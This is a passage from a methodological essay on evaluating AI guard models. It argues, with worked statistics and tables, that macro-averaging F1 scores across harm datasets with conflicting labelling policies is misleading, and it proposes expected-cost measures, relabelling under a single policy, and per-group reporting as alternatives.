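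Strong correlations may also reflect general capability. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, which found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's overall capability. Suppose that benchmarks A and B each correlate at 0.80 with general capability G and have nothing else in common. They will then correlate with each other at 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. To see what is left after removing capability, researchers can compute the partial correlation:

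(r_AB − r_AG · r_BG) / √((1 − r_AG²)(1 − r_BG²))

If A and B correlate at 0.70, this comes to 0.06/0.36, or about 0.17. An apparently respectable agreement would be almost entirely capability.

Desai and colleagues found that BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, has the same problem as the social-intelligence test. Its accuracy score correlates more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can get this wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning. The researchers did not control for general ability in their other comparisons, but they say future work could.

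Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, proposes handling this problem by combining two ways of modelling benchmark scores. The first looks for common factors behind the scores, but the dominant factor often turns out to be little more than model size. The second, scaling laws, predicts performance from size but ignores measurement error. In the combined model, size affects a set of capabilities and the capabilities affect the scores, with some error. On results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, this removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than scaling laws did. The thesis is about capabilities, not safety, but the same structure would suit guard models, which developers usually build by fine-tuning a general language model.

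Guard models seem to perform better when the underlying model is larger or of higher quality. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that reason before answering, reports that larger guard models detect unsafe content better than smaller ones in the same family. Guard models built on Qwen generally beat those built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma at a similar size. General reading ability is useful for a buyer to know about, but it isn't the same as skill at detecting harm. An average over harm datasets could therefore be a decent guide to how well a guard model reads text in general, but a poor guide to whose definition of harm it applies.

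### Applying the test to guard models

Almost all of this evidence comes from rankings of chat models. Refusing a request involves choosing a response, whereas a guard model only classifies the text, so correlations found among chat models may not hold among guard models. As a rough check, the figures below give rank correlations between pairs of datasets in the Qwen team's table, excluding the two all-harmful sets. They are calculated over the five entries in the running example (PolyGuard, WildGuard, NemoGuard and the two modes of Qwen3Guard-8B).

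| | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 1.0 | | | |
| Aegis | −0.9 | −0.9 | | |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| WildGuardTest | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.7 | −0.6 |

ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation rank the five identically, while Aegis and WildGuardTest rank them in nearly the opposite order. Aegis agrees much more closely with WildGuardTest than with its successor. If all five datasets measured one skill, we would expect every pair of rankings to correlate positively.

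With only five entries, a correlation as strong as 0.9 in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Two of the entries are modes of the same model, although leaving out either one only changes the correlation between ToxicChat and Aegis from −0.9 to −0.8. The competitors are also in the running example because they had the highest averages. A model that is weak on one dataset needs to be strong on another to get such an average, so this selection pushes the correlations down. Because the scores are F1, the negative correlations may come partly from base rates and partly from policy.

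Guard models also disagree with one another about identical texts. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) had three of them judge the same answers from chatbots that consult documents. They flagged similar shares of the answers (14% for LlamaGuard, 17% for ShieldGemma and 20% for WildGuard). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was 0.66 for LlamaGuard and WildGuard but only 0.47 and 0.48 for the other two pairs. Each guard model was more sensitive to particular kinds of harm.

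No study of guard models seems to have used Campbell and Fiske's full design. Kang and colleagues came fairly close by testing 19 guard models on examples from eight fields. On examples based on Instagram's policy, the average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity, so the models do worse on some categories than others. But each example is labeled under only one field's policy, so the texts and policies vary together.

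A direct test would separate them. Researchers could take 200 texts from each of five datasets and have three people label every text under each of the five datasets' guidelines. That would take 15,000 judgements, about a sixth of the number that three experts made for *Multi2AV-Safety*. Every guard model would then classify all 1,000 texts once. Its score on texts from source s under guideline g would be

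score = overall mean + model + source + guideline + model × source + model × guideline + remainder

where each term is an effect on the score. The "model" term is how much better or worse a guard model does everywhere, and it is what an average is supposed to estimate. The "model × source" term is how much it gains or loses on particular kinds of text, and "model × guideline" is how well it fits particular policies. For chat models, Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a study by Gringras which found that the interaction between model and benchmark accounted for most of the variation and that scores barely generalised from one benchmark to another.

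The study would need to use recall and the false-positive rate instead of F1, because changing the guideline also changes the base rate. It would need separate results for categories such as violence and privacy, which would serve as the traits. It would also need several dozen guard models, preferably from many developers, since models that share a base model or training data aren't independent. Each base model's score on general tests would show how much of the agreement is due to capability alone.

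*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) introduces GuardZoo, which contains 32,460 examples from nine sources, including Aegis 2.0, ToxicChat, BeaverTails and OpenAI Moderation. Several language models relabelled the examples under one taxonomy of 15 categories, and people settled difficult cases. Texts whose original labels are still available therefore have labels under two policies. Researchers could run a few dozen guard models on these texts and rank them on each dataset, first with the original labels and then with the new ones. If the rankings were much more similar across datasets under the shared taxonomy, policy differences would explain most of the original disagreement. Any remaining differences would have to come from the texts themselves or from noise.

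## Can an average be defended if its parts measure different things?

Desai and colleagues found weak correlations between safety benchmarks. That counts against averaging the scores only if we expect the benchmarks to reflect one underlying skill, and defenders of averaging don't have to expect that. A household's cost of living, for example, combines the prices of rent, bread and bus tickets, even though we don't expect those prices to rise and fall together.

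### Reflective scales and formative indices

In a reflective measure, the construct causes the scores. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, gives the example of how much autonomy employees feel they have. Their autonomy affects how far they agree with several statements about deciding how to do their own work. In symbols,

xᵢ = λᵢ · ξ + δᵢ

where xᵢ is the answer to statement i, ξ is the construct, λᵢ is the strength of its effect and δᵢ is everything else that affects the answer. Since all the answers depend on ξ, they should correlate, and dropping one statement shouldn't change what the scale measures.

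In a formative index, the parts make up the total:

c = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

When the parts of an average measure different things, they can correlate positively, negatively or not at all. According to Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, the sociologist Hubert Blalock seems to have been the first to distinguish measures that cause a variable from measures caused by it, in the 1960s, and the distinction became more widely known after a 1991 article by Bollen and Lennox.

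A consumer price index is a clear example of a formative index. Statisticians choose a basket of goods and weight each price change by its share of household spending. Suppose a household spends 40% of its budget on rent and 15% on food. If rent rises by 5%, food gets 2% cheaper, and other prices don't change, the index rises by 0.40 × 5 − 0.15 × 2 = 1.7%. Although rent and food prices moved in opposite directions, 1.7% is exactly how much more the same basket costs.

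The Apgar score for newborns is harder to classify. A doctor or midwife gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, and staff use the total to judge how much help the baby needs. Each sign is included because it matters to that decision, which makes the score formative. But a lack of oxygen can affect all five signs, so one could also read the score as reflective.

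To tell the two apart, Bollen and Bauldry suggest imagining a change in the construct and asking whether all the indicators would change with it. The answer for guard models is mixed. A better grasp of language would probably raise scores on every harm dataset, as in a reflective measure. But learning Aegis's label guideline would raise the score on Aegis and might lower the score on ToxicChat.

Correlations can't settle the question. Edwards warns that low correlations may only mean that a reflective test was badly designed. So a developer who set out to measure one skill can't defend the average by calling it formative after finding weak correlations.

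### What the defence requires

A formative index needs a stated purpose, parts that cover it, a reason for the weights, a common direction, and units that users can trade off against one another. A price index does well on all five, while the usual average of F1 scores does much worse. The purpose of a price index is to track the cost of a basket, the basket covers most household spending, the weights are spending shares, a higher price is always worse for the buyer, and everything is in money.

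Ranking guard models "in general" is too vague a purpose to determine which datasets belong in the average. Choosing a filter for a public English-language chatbot would be specific enough, but the Qwen team's seven datasets cover that purpose unevenly. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests contain no safe messages, which make up most of such a chatbot's traffic, and two of the other five datasets are versions of Aegis. Such gaps matter more in a formative index than in a reflective one. Avila, Stinson and colleagues (2015), in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*, note that formative indicators are not interchangeable, so removing one can change the meaning of the index.

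They also found no consensus on how to combine the parts. Researchers have derived weights from people's choices, from statistical models and from their own judgement. In a macro average, the weights depend only on which datasets someone included.

Equal weights don't produce equal influence either, as the wide spread of scores on HarmBench showed. Edwards expresses this through the variance of a composite:

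V(c) = Σ wₖ² · V(xₖ) + 2 Σ wⱼwₖ · C(xⱼ, xₖ)

where V is a variance, C is a covariance and the second sum runs over all pairs of parts. To see how much each dataset matters, we can credit it with its weight times its covariance with the average. Among the five entries in the running example, HarmBench accounts for 91% of the variance in the average, mostly because of NemoGuard's low score. The other six datasets account for only 9% between them, since their contributions largely cancel out.

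A higher F1 means closer agreement with a dataset's labels. Most companies have one policy, so a higher F1 may not be better for them on every dataset. If a company is as permissive as ToxicChat's annotators, a guard model that agrees closely with Aegis's stricter labels will flag messages that the company wants to allow, so part of the model's Aegis score should count against it.

The weakest point of such an average is its units, because one point of F1 corresponds to different numbers of errors on different benchmarks. A perfect model loses one point if it misses two prompts on SimpleSafetyTests or about five on WildGuard's version of HarmBench. On ToxicChat, a model with a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.08 gains one point by catching seven more harmful messages or by raising 18 fewer false alarms. A macro average weights all these changes equally, so two misses on SimpleSafetyTests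 cancel out 18 avoided false alarms on ToxicChat. A company might accept that trade-off, but nobody chose it, and it changes with the model's other errors because F1 is not linear in them.

*AI Cartography* (2026) proves more generally that two systems can have the same total score but different abilities if the test items depend on more than one ability. This isn't a problem for a price index, because buyers can compare rent and food in money. EQ-5D, a questionnaire on five aspects of health, has no such common unit, so health researchers have had to calculate weights by asking members of the public to choose between different states of health. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* uses EQ-5D as one of two examples in its comparison of reflective and formative models.

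### The average as expected performance

The best case for averaging starts from a precise purpose, which is to predict how well a guard model will do in a particular product. Suppose that a share wₖ of the product's messages is of kind k, and that the shares add up to 1. As in Hu's formula, a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs λ. If cₖ is the mean cost for messages of kind k, the mean cost over all messages is

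E[cost] = Σ wₖ · cₖ

This is the law of total expectation, and it holds no matter how the costs on different kinds of message correlate. If λ = 1, the cost is the error rate, so accuracy averages in the same way.

To use benchmarks for this, a company needs datasets that are fair samples of each kind of message, weights that match its traffic, and labels that follow the policy it applies to those messages. That policy can differ between messages. A vendor might sell one guard model to a children's game, a news site and a bank, each with its own policy, and judge each verdict by that customer's policy. Datasets with incompatible definitions of harm could then represent different customers, and the weighted average would be the vendor's overall error rate. So conflicting definitions don't by themselves make an average meaningless. But a company with a single policy can't use this argument,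 because it would be counting errors under policies it doesn't apply.

The WildChat weights in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* are of this kind. The table multiplies them by the failure rates of Claude 3 Haiku, a chat model. (The paper's own results for the last two rows don't follow from its formula and seem to have changed places, so the last column is a fresh calculation.)

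| Type of request | Not refused | Share of real messages | Failures per 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 0.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 0.7 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 15 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 90 |

Violence has the highest failure rate, but sexual content accounts for 85% of the expected failures. These figures assume that real requests are as hard to handle as the benchmark's and that every failure is equally bad. To estimate total harm rather than count failures, a company needs to know how severe each kind of failure is. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that the paper reviews, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 give a principled reason for the levels.

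About 79% of the 210 rely mainly or solely on the share of cases that a model passes or fails. These shares are means over messages, so the argument from expected performance applies to them. It doesn't apply to F1, because no fixed scheme of points for hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes (true negatives) has F1 as its mean. Adding correct passes leaves F1 unchanged but would move any mean of points per message towards the points for a correct pass.

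The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose two guard models each see 9,000 messages from ordinary chat, 90 of them harmful, and 1,000 from a forum full of jailbreak attempts, 800 of them harmful.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat: hits / false alarms / misses | 72 / 178 / 18 | 63 / 27 / 27 |
| Ordinary chat: F1 | 0.424 | **0.700** |
| Forum: hits / false alarms / misses | 720 / 20 / 80 | 480 / 10 / 320 |
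| Forum: F1 | **0.935** | 0.744 |
| Plain mean of the F1 scores | 0.679 | **0.722** |
| Mean weighted by traffic | 0.475 | **0.704** |
| F1 on all messages together | **0.843** | 0.739 |
| Accuracy | **97.0%** | 96.2% |
| Cost per message if λ = 5 | **0.069** | 0.177 |

Model B has the higher average F1 even when the weights match the traffic. But it makes 384 errors to model A's 296, and its errors do more harm in total as long as a miss is at least as bad as a false alarm. Averaging accuracy or harm per message over the two kinds of traffic with these weights gives the same result as calculating it from all 10,000 messages at once.

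### Benchmarks that point in opposite directions

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show, in a study of chat models rather than guard models, how a composite can go wrong when its parts conflict. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench give credit for refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard gives credit for answering harmless requests that sound harmful. A higher score is better by each benchmark's standard. The models' abilities on the first two correlate at 0.89, but both correlate at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, so the mean of the three correlations is −0.18.

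When the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that refusing its harmless requests raised the composite, the two negative correlations became positive and the mean rose to 0.78, which follows arithmetically from the reversal. The composite also became easier to estimate from a short test. The researchers gave each new model 25 adaptively chosen questions and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking on the full composite. The rank correlation was 0.79 for the raw version and 0.96 for the reversed one.

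The reversed composite is a good reflective scale, but it measures strictness. A model that refused every request would get the top score, which hardly any buyer wants. A formative index of good behaviour should keep the original direction, because buyers want harmful requests refused and harmless ones answered. The negative correlation then reflects a real trade-off, and the index needs weights for how much each side matters.

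Weighting the three benchmarks equally favours refusal, because two of them reward it. A model that refuses everything averages (100 + 100 + 0)/3 = 67, and one that answers everything averages 33. If harmful and harmless requests each had half the weight, both models would get 50. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also criticise unweighted averages because they give extra weight to behaviours that several benchmarks measure and let a model raise its score by refusing indiscriminately.

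### Would the ranking hold on other benchmarks?

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates how far a ranking depends on the particular tests that researchers happened to use. It splits the variance in scores into lasting differences between models and several kinds of interaction. If every model takes n_b benchmarks in n_s technical set-ups, the coefficient for the average score is

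G = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(mb)/n_b + σ²(ms)/n_s + σ²(rest)/(n_b · n_s))

Here σ²(m) is the variance between models that is consistent across benchmarks and set-ups. The interaction σ²(mb) is large when some models do better on one benchmark and others on another, and σ²(ms) is the equivalent for set-ups. A coefficient of 1 means the models would have the same relative scores on any similar benchmarks, and 0 means the average does not predict how they would compare.

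In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six chat models on benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model and may, for example, split a question into several calls. One model had no usable sycophancy scores, so the main analysis covers five.

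The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for 58.8% of the random variance. Gringras's figures imply that the lasting differences between models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, while the error in a model's average is about 4.5 points. Using twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds is projected to raise the coefficient to 0.51.

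The interval is so wide because five models are too few to estimate how much models differ. The estimate also depends on the analysis. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, is 0.37 with a method that can include all six models, and drops to 0 in the data before exclusions. All three intervals start at 0 and extend to at least 0.75. Gringras reasonably concludes that a single composite shouldn't decide whether to deploy a model, since a number used for that decision needs evidence that it is reliable. But a critic can't cite 0.251 as proof that composites are unreliable, because the same data are compatible with a highly reliable one.

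A defender of formative indices can also object to the test. Gringras treats the four benchmarks as a random sample of possible benchmarks, so the interaction between model and benchmark counts as error. But if the four benchmarks define the index, as a basket of goods defines a price index, there is no wider population to generalise to, and the interaction term σ²(mb)/n_b belongs in the numerator as well as the denominator. A rough calculation from the published components then gives a coefficient of 0.7 or higher, although five models are too few to trust this figure either.

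The right version depends on what the user wants to infer. Someone who only wants to compare models on these four benchmarks can treat the benchmarks as fixed, and needs only enough questions to keep sampling error small. The lower figure applies when someone uses the average to choose a model for other tasks, because they are generalising beyond the four. This is usually the case for buyers of guard models, who want to know how a model will handle their own traffic. Nobody seems to have calculated the coefficient for guard models, but ToxicChat and Aegis rank the five entries in nearly opposite orders, so the interaction is probably large there too.

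### Is a formative index a measurement?

Edwards rejects formative measurement. He argues that if the parts make up the whole, they can't also cause it, because a cause has to be distinct from its effect. The resulting composite has no clear meaning. He compares it to a survey question that asks for a single rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and cooperation with colleagues, where nobody can tell which of the three a high rating refers to. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* calls formative models "measurement by fiat", because an analyst or authority decrees which criteria count, as in professional accreditation.

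*In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2017) replies to seven criticisms of this kind and argues that critics often confuse two sorts of formative indicator. Causal indicators affect something that exists apart from them. For example, divorce and moving house can add to a person's exposure to stress, as can events the researcher didn't record. Composite indicators add up to a composite that contains nothing else.

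This reply does little to defend an average of F1 scores, which is a composite. Bollen and Bauldry say composites are a matter of convenience and their parts may have no concept in common. Kruasom (2026) adds in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* that a weighting rule can define a score without establishing that the score means anything.

The objection does not apply to the expected cost per message, because that figure isn't meant to reveal a hidden trait. A guard model's errors cost a product some amount whether or not anyone calculates it, and the company can check a benchmark-based estimate of that amount by labelling a random sample of its own messages.

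Edwards also complains that formative models leave no room for errors in the parts, and that complaint does apply here. The law of total expectation is exact, but the traffic shares and labels that a company puts into it are estimates. In the invented example, model A's expected harm is 0.069 per message if a tenth of the traffic comes from the forum, but 0.049 if the true share is a twentieth.

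## What could be reported instead of one average?

An expected cost is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it, and different harm datasets have conflicting labels. The most direct remedy is to relabel all the texts under one policy.

### Relabelling under one policy

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (May 2026) relabelled the nine sources in GuardZoo under one taxonomy of 15 categories. Three language models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) labelled every example from scratch, and a label was accepted only if all three gave the same verdict and named the same categories. They agreed on 20,133 of the 32,460 examples, and professional annotators decided the other 12,327.

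The texts then follow one policy, but scores on them can still differ widely. The team held out all the ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation examples, fine-tuned several guard models on most of the rest, and tested them on both the sources used in training and the held-out ones.

| Fine-tuned model | Familiar sources: accuracy | Familiar sources: F1 | Held-out sources: accuracy | Held-out sources: F1 |
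|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 89.0 | 91.3 | 81.5 | 36.9 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 88.2 | 90.5 | 84.8 | 66.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 83.9 | 65.6 |

Qwen3Guard's F1 fell by 54 points and its accuracy by less than 8. To see how much of this the base rate explains, we can work backwards from the two scores. If a model's accuracy is A, its hits as a share of all examples are

hits = F1 · (1 − A) / (2(1 − F1))

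On the held-out sources, Qwen3Guard correctly flags 5.4% of all examples as harmful and ShieldGemma correctly flags 15.4%, so at least 15.4% of the examples must be harmful. Even if every Qwen3Guard error were a missed harmful example, the harmful share would be no more than 24%. GuardZoo as a whole is about half harmful, so the familiar sources must be 57% to 60% harmful.

If Qwen3Guard had kept its error rates from the familiar sources, the lower base rate alone would have reduced its F1 to between 61 and 71. That accounts for 20 to 30 points of the 54-point drop. The rest comes from a drop in recall, from at least 96% to somewhere between 23% and 35%. Accuracy barely reflected the lower recall because a model that flagged nothing would have been 76% to 85% accurate. For Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the same calculation gives an F1 of about 61 to 71. Their actual scores fall within that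 range, so the lower base rate could explain their entire decline.

The new labels also reflect a particular policy. GuardZoo's taxonomy includes copyright violations and controversial politics, which are not among OpenAI's five categories. Under the original labels, about 13% of the held-out examples would be harmful, assuming that GuardZoo's copy of ToxicChat has the usual 7%. Under the new labels, the share is at least 15%, so the common policy seems to be stricter than the two it replaced. The relabelled ToxicChat suits a company with a similarly strict policy, but it is a worse test than the original for a more permissive company. Publishing both sets of labels would let each company use the set closer to its own policy.

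Relabelling is expensive, too. The annotation firm kept a core team of 20 to 30 people who had passed an exam, and it audited their work daily. Even so, 62% of the labels come from agreement among three commercial models, which may make the same mistakes. CourtGuard's narrower audit needed far fewer human decisions.

### Giving the guard model the policy

A tester can instead give the guard model each dataset's policy, unchanged, along with the text. A model that follows instructions well should then be as strict as each policy requires.

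OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models trained to classify text under whatever policy the user supplies. In an internal test, each model received several policies at once, and a text counted as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under all of them. The larger model labeled 46.3% of texts correctly and the smaller 43.6%, compared with 32.5% and 32.1% for the general models they were built from. These figures look low because the scoring is all-or-nothing. If errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy with five policies, or 93% with ten.

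When given a policy, the larger model had an F1 of 82.9 on OpenAI Moderation and 79.3 on ToxicChat. In the Qwen team's table, Qwen3Guard-8B gets similar scores on both (81.3 and 82.8), but only in loose mode. The two tests differ in other ways, but a written policy seems able to largely replace choosing a mode. OpenAI had its own internal policies for the first dataset. For ToxicChat, it adapted them into a short prompt, so that score also depends on how well the prompt matches what ToxicChat's annotators had in mind.

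Many datasets come without a policy that a model could read. *LPG* (2026), which introduces a guard model that reads a policy, had to construct policies for HarmBench and WildGuardTest from the benchmarks' lists of categories. A policy written after the labelling may differ from the guideline the annotators followed. Reading a policy for every message is also slow. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to decide which content its policy-reading model should assess. It also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than that model.

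A model given a policy may not follow it. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) test this in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* by having people label the same images under five policies. L1 permits everything, and L5 forbids even a kiss. The images come in 62 pairs, each an unsafe image and a copy edited to remove the unsafe detail. The table gives accuracy for L1, where no image is unsafe, and F1 for the other four policies.

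| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
| The same, fine-tuned on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, fine-tuned on L5 | 41 | 19 | 41 | 73 | 84 |
| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| GLM-4V-9B, a general model | 0 | 15 | 28 | 68 | 73 |

Fine-tuning on L1 produced a model that called every image safe whatever the policy said. Since the images are the same in every column, their difficulty can't explain such failures. The share of images counted as unsafe still varies, from 0% under L1 to 59% under L5. GLM-4V-9B scores 73 under L5, one point less than it would get by flagging every image, and its zero under L1 means it flagged every image there.

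Piao and colleagues nevertheless summarise the five columns in a macro average, which mixes accuracy with F1. A model that never flagged anything would score 20 on that average. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) has a more informative measure of whether a guard model handles an image correctly when a policy change reverses the right answer. It also reports an "Overall" score that averages four F1 scores. *SingGuard* (2026) makes similar test cases with little effort by adding or deleting rules in existing datasets so that the correct label for a text changes.

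The dataset from Kang and colleagues ties each example to a written rule. They extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents, then used language models with weak safety training to write texts that break each rule, along with safe counterparts, for a total of over 100,000 examples. This makes it clear which policy a label follows and keeps the base rate near 50%. But the labels depend on the models having followed instructions, and most of the policies come from Western institutions and global platforms.

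Even with balanced data and written rules, F1 can mislead. On the legal examples, LlamaGuard 2 has an F1 of 62 and a recall of 87%, while Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail has an F1 of 46 and a recall of 33%. If half of these examples are harmful, Bedrock also flagged about 11% of the safe ones and LlamaGuard 2 about 92%, so LlamaGuard 2 was slightly more likely to flag a safe text than a harmful one, despite its higher F1.

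### Restricting which scores may be compared

Mozilla.ai's registry, described in *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, leaves labels and models unchanged and records five things with each score: the dataset revision, the label mapping (which labels count as positive), the metric, the threshold policy and the harness (the software that ran the test). The registry's software compares two scores only if all five match. It does not put results from two releases of ToxicChat in one column, or compare an F1 at the best possible threshold with an F1 at 0.5. It also leaves missing scores blank instead of recording them as zero, and flags models that were trained on the test's dataset.

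Under this rule, the Qwen team could not have averaged strict and loose scores into a single 90.0, because switching modes changes the label mapping. The rule also keeps the different versions of HarmBench separate.

Following this rule leaves many gaps in the table, because results that two developers publish about their own models usually come from different harnesses. Someone has to run both models again before comparing them. The rule also doesn't establish what a dataset measures. Two scores on Aegis may match in all five respects and still reflect only how well each model fits Aegis's policy.

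### Linking benchmarks on one scale

When different models have taken different tests, a statistical model can fill in the gaps. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this for general AI capabilities. They assume that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b is how steeply scores on b rise with capability, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which keeps scores between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so only about a fifth of the possible combinations had a score. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed both with one benchmark, WinoGrande.

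A model can get a higher plain average just by taking easier tests, and this method corrects for that. The benchmarks must have enough models in common, and Ho and colleagues dropped any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The weights are still arbitrary, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence, as it would in a macro average.

The researchers acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities. They use one for simplicity, and it works fairly well for capabilities. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains 81% of the variance on average. The remaining errors can be informative. For example, Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

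The assumption is much riskier for harm datasets. If every α_b is positive, the formula ranks the models in the same order on every dataset. But Qwen3Guard-8B's strict mode scores much higher than its loose mode on Aegis and much lower on ToxicChat, and no values of C_m can reproduce both results. The best fit would give the two modes similar capabilities and treat both gaps as noise, even though a buyer needs to know about them. If the scores were F1, differences in the datasets' base rates would also be counted as differences in difficulty.

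Researchers disagree about whether one dimension is enough for safety tests of chat models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives each chat model a single "latent safety ability". Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who needed three factors for eight benchmarks, recommend reporting separate abilities where benchmarks diverge. This need not require many questions. Three tests of 25 questions each, less than 2% of their full set, ranked new models on the three abilities much as the full set did, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94.

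A scale for guard models would need at least a second number, for strictness, and a term that lowers the score when a model's strictness is far from the dataset's. Fitting the scale would take results from many more guard models than the ten in the Qwen team's table.

### A report on two guard models

Until such a scale exists, a report can show the separate scores behind the average. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) provide suitable data in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*. They collected four groups of posts from the social network Bluesky and labelled them all under Bluesky's policy. Two researchers judged each post independently, and a third settled disagreements. The models they tested included Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral, a guard model designed to accept different policies.

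A report on these two could begin with the conditions of the test:

- **Policy:** Bluesky's full moderation policy, about 3,000 words, given to both models.
- **Threshold:** each model's own safe-or-unsafe verdict, with no tuning on the test posts.
- **Labels:** agreement between the first two annotators was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa.

The table below uses counts reconstructed from the published percentages. Each difference is Shieldstral's rate minus Llama Guard's, in percentage points, with a 95% interval.

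| Posts | Number | Base rate | Llama Guard 4: recall / false-positive rate | Shieldstral: recall / false-positive rate | Difference in recall | Difference in false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 988 | 2.4% | 50% / 6% | 96% / 33% | 46 (23 to 69) | 26 (23 to 30) |
| Flagged by Bluesky | 904 | 83% | 61% / 26% | 97% / 89% | 37 (33 to 41) | 62 (51 to 73) |
| Similar to those, but not flagged | 988 | 35% | 52% / 14% | 96% / 48% | 44 (38 to 50) | 34 (29 to 40) |
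| From verified organisations | 965 | 0% | none / 4% | none / 7% | none | 3 (1 to 5) |

Both models judged the same posts, so the uncertainty depends on where they disagreed. If only Shieldstral flags b of n posts and only Llama Guard flags c, the difference is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The random sample has 24 harmful posts, of which Shieldstral caught 23 and Llama Guard 12. Shieldstral missed only one, so c is at most 1 and b at most 12, and the standard error is at most 0.118, or about 12 points. The published figures don't give exact values for b and c, so the table uses the largest possible values. A developer with the raw verdicts could report narrower intervals.

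These intervals cover sampling error within each group of posts. A prediction interval for another platform would need results from many platforms, and these come from only one.

The table shows that Shieldstral flags far more posts of every kind than Llama Guard does, which you can't see from an average. Over the three groups that contain harmful posts, Shieldstral has a macro-average F1 of 0.57 and Llama Guard 0.52. The random sample gets one third of the weight in that average, although it is the only group that represents ordinary traffic.

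An average with stated weights would look different. For a platform like Bluesky, the random sample should get all the weight, because the researchers drew it uniformly from the site's posts. The other groups help to diagnose errors. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs λ, the costs per post are

Llama Guard 4: (62 + 12λ) / 988

Shieldstral: (315 + λ) / 988

Flagging nothing: 24λ / 988

Flagging nothing is best if a miss is less than about 5 times as bad as a false alarm. Llama Guard is best between 5 and 23 times, and Shieldstral above 23. Because there are so few harmful posts, the threshold of 23 could plausibly be as low as about 15 or as high as about 45.

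The report should also include a general-purpose model as a baseline. Llama 4, from which Meta made Llama Guard 4, caught 20 of the 24 harmful posts with 46 false alarms when given the same policy. It caught more harmful posts than Llama Guard and raised fewer false alarms, so a buyer who can afford to run it may not want either guard model.

Most of the work in producing such a report is labelling. Estimating a recall of 50% to within 5 points takes about 385 harmful posts, and at a base rate of 2.4%, finding that many means labelling roughly 16,000 randomly chosen posts. Developers can compare models with less labelling by using groups with a higher share of harmful posts, but recall on those groups may not carry over to ordinary posts.

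### Buyers who need one number

A buyer has to choose one model and may not have time to study a seven-column table. If a report gives only the separate figures, readers will combine them by eye, probably less consistently than a formula would. This is a good reason to publish a single number, but not to make it the mean F1. The expected cost per post is also a single number, and the buyer can use it to choose a model after estimating λ and the base rate.

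Many buyers can't estimate λ precisely, but they often don't need to. In this example, a moderation team only has to decide whether missing a harmful post is worse than 23 false alarms. If each false alarm sends a post to a human reviewer, the team can weigh one missed post against the staff time for 23 reviews. A team with a fixed number of reviewers can instead set a maximum false-positive rate and pick the model with the highest recall within that limit. A limit of 10% on ordinary posts would rule out Shieldstral.

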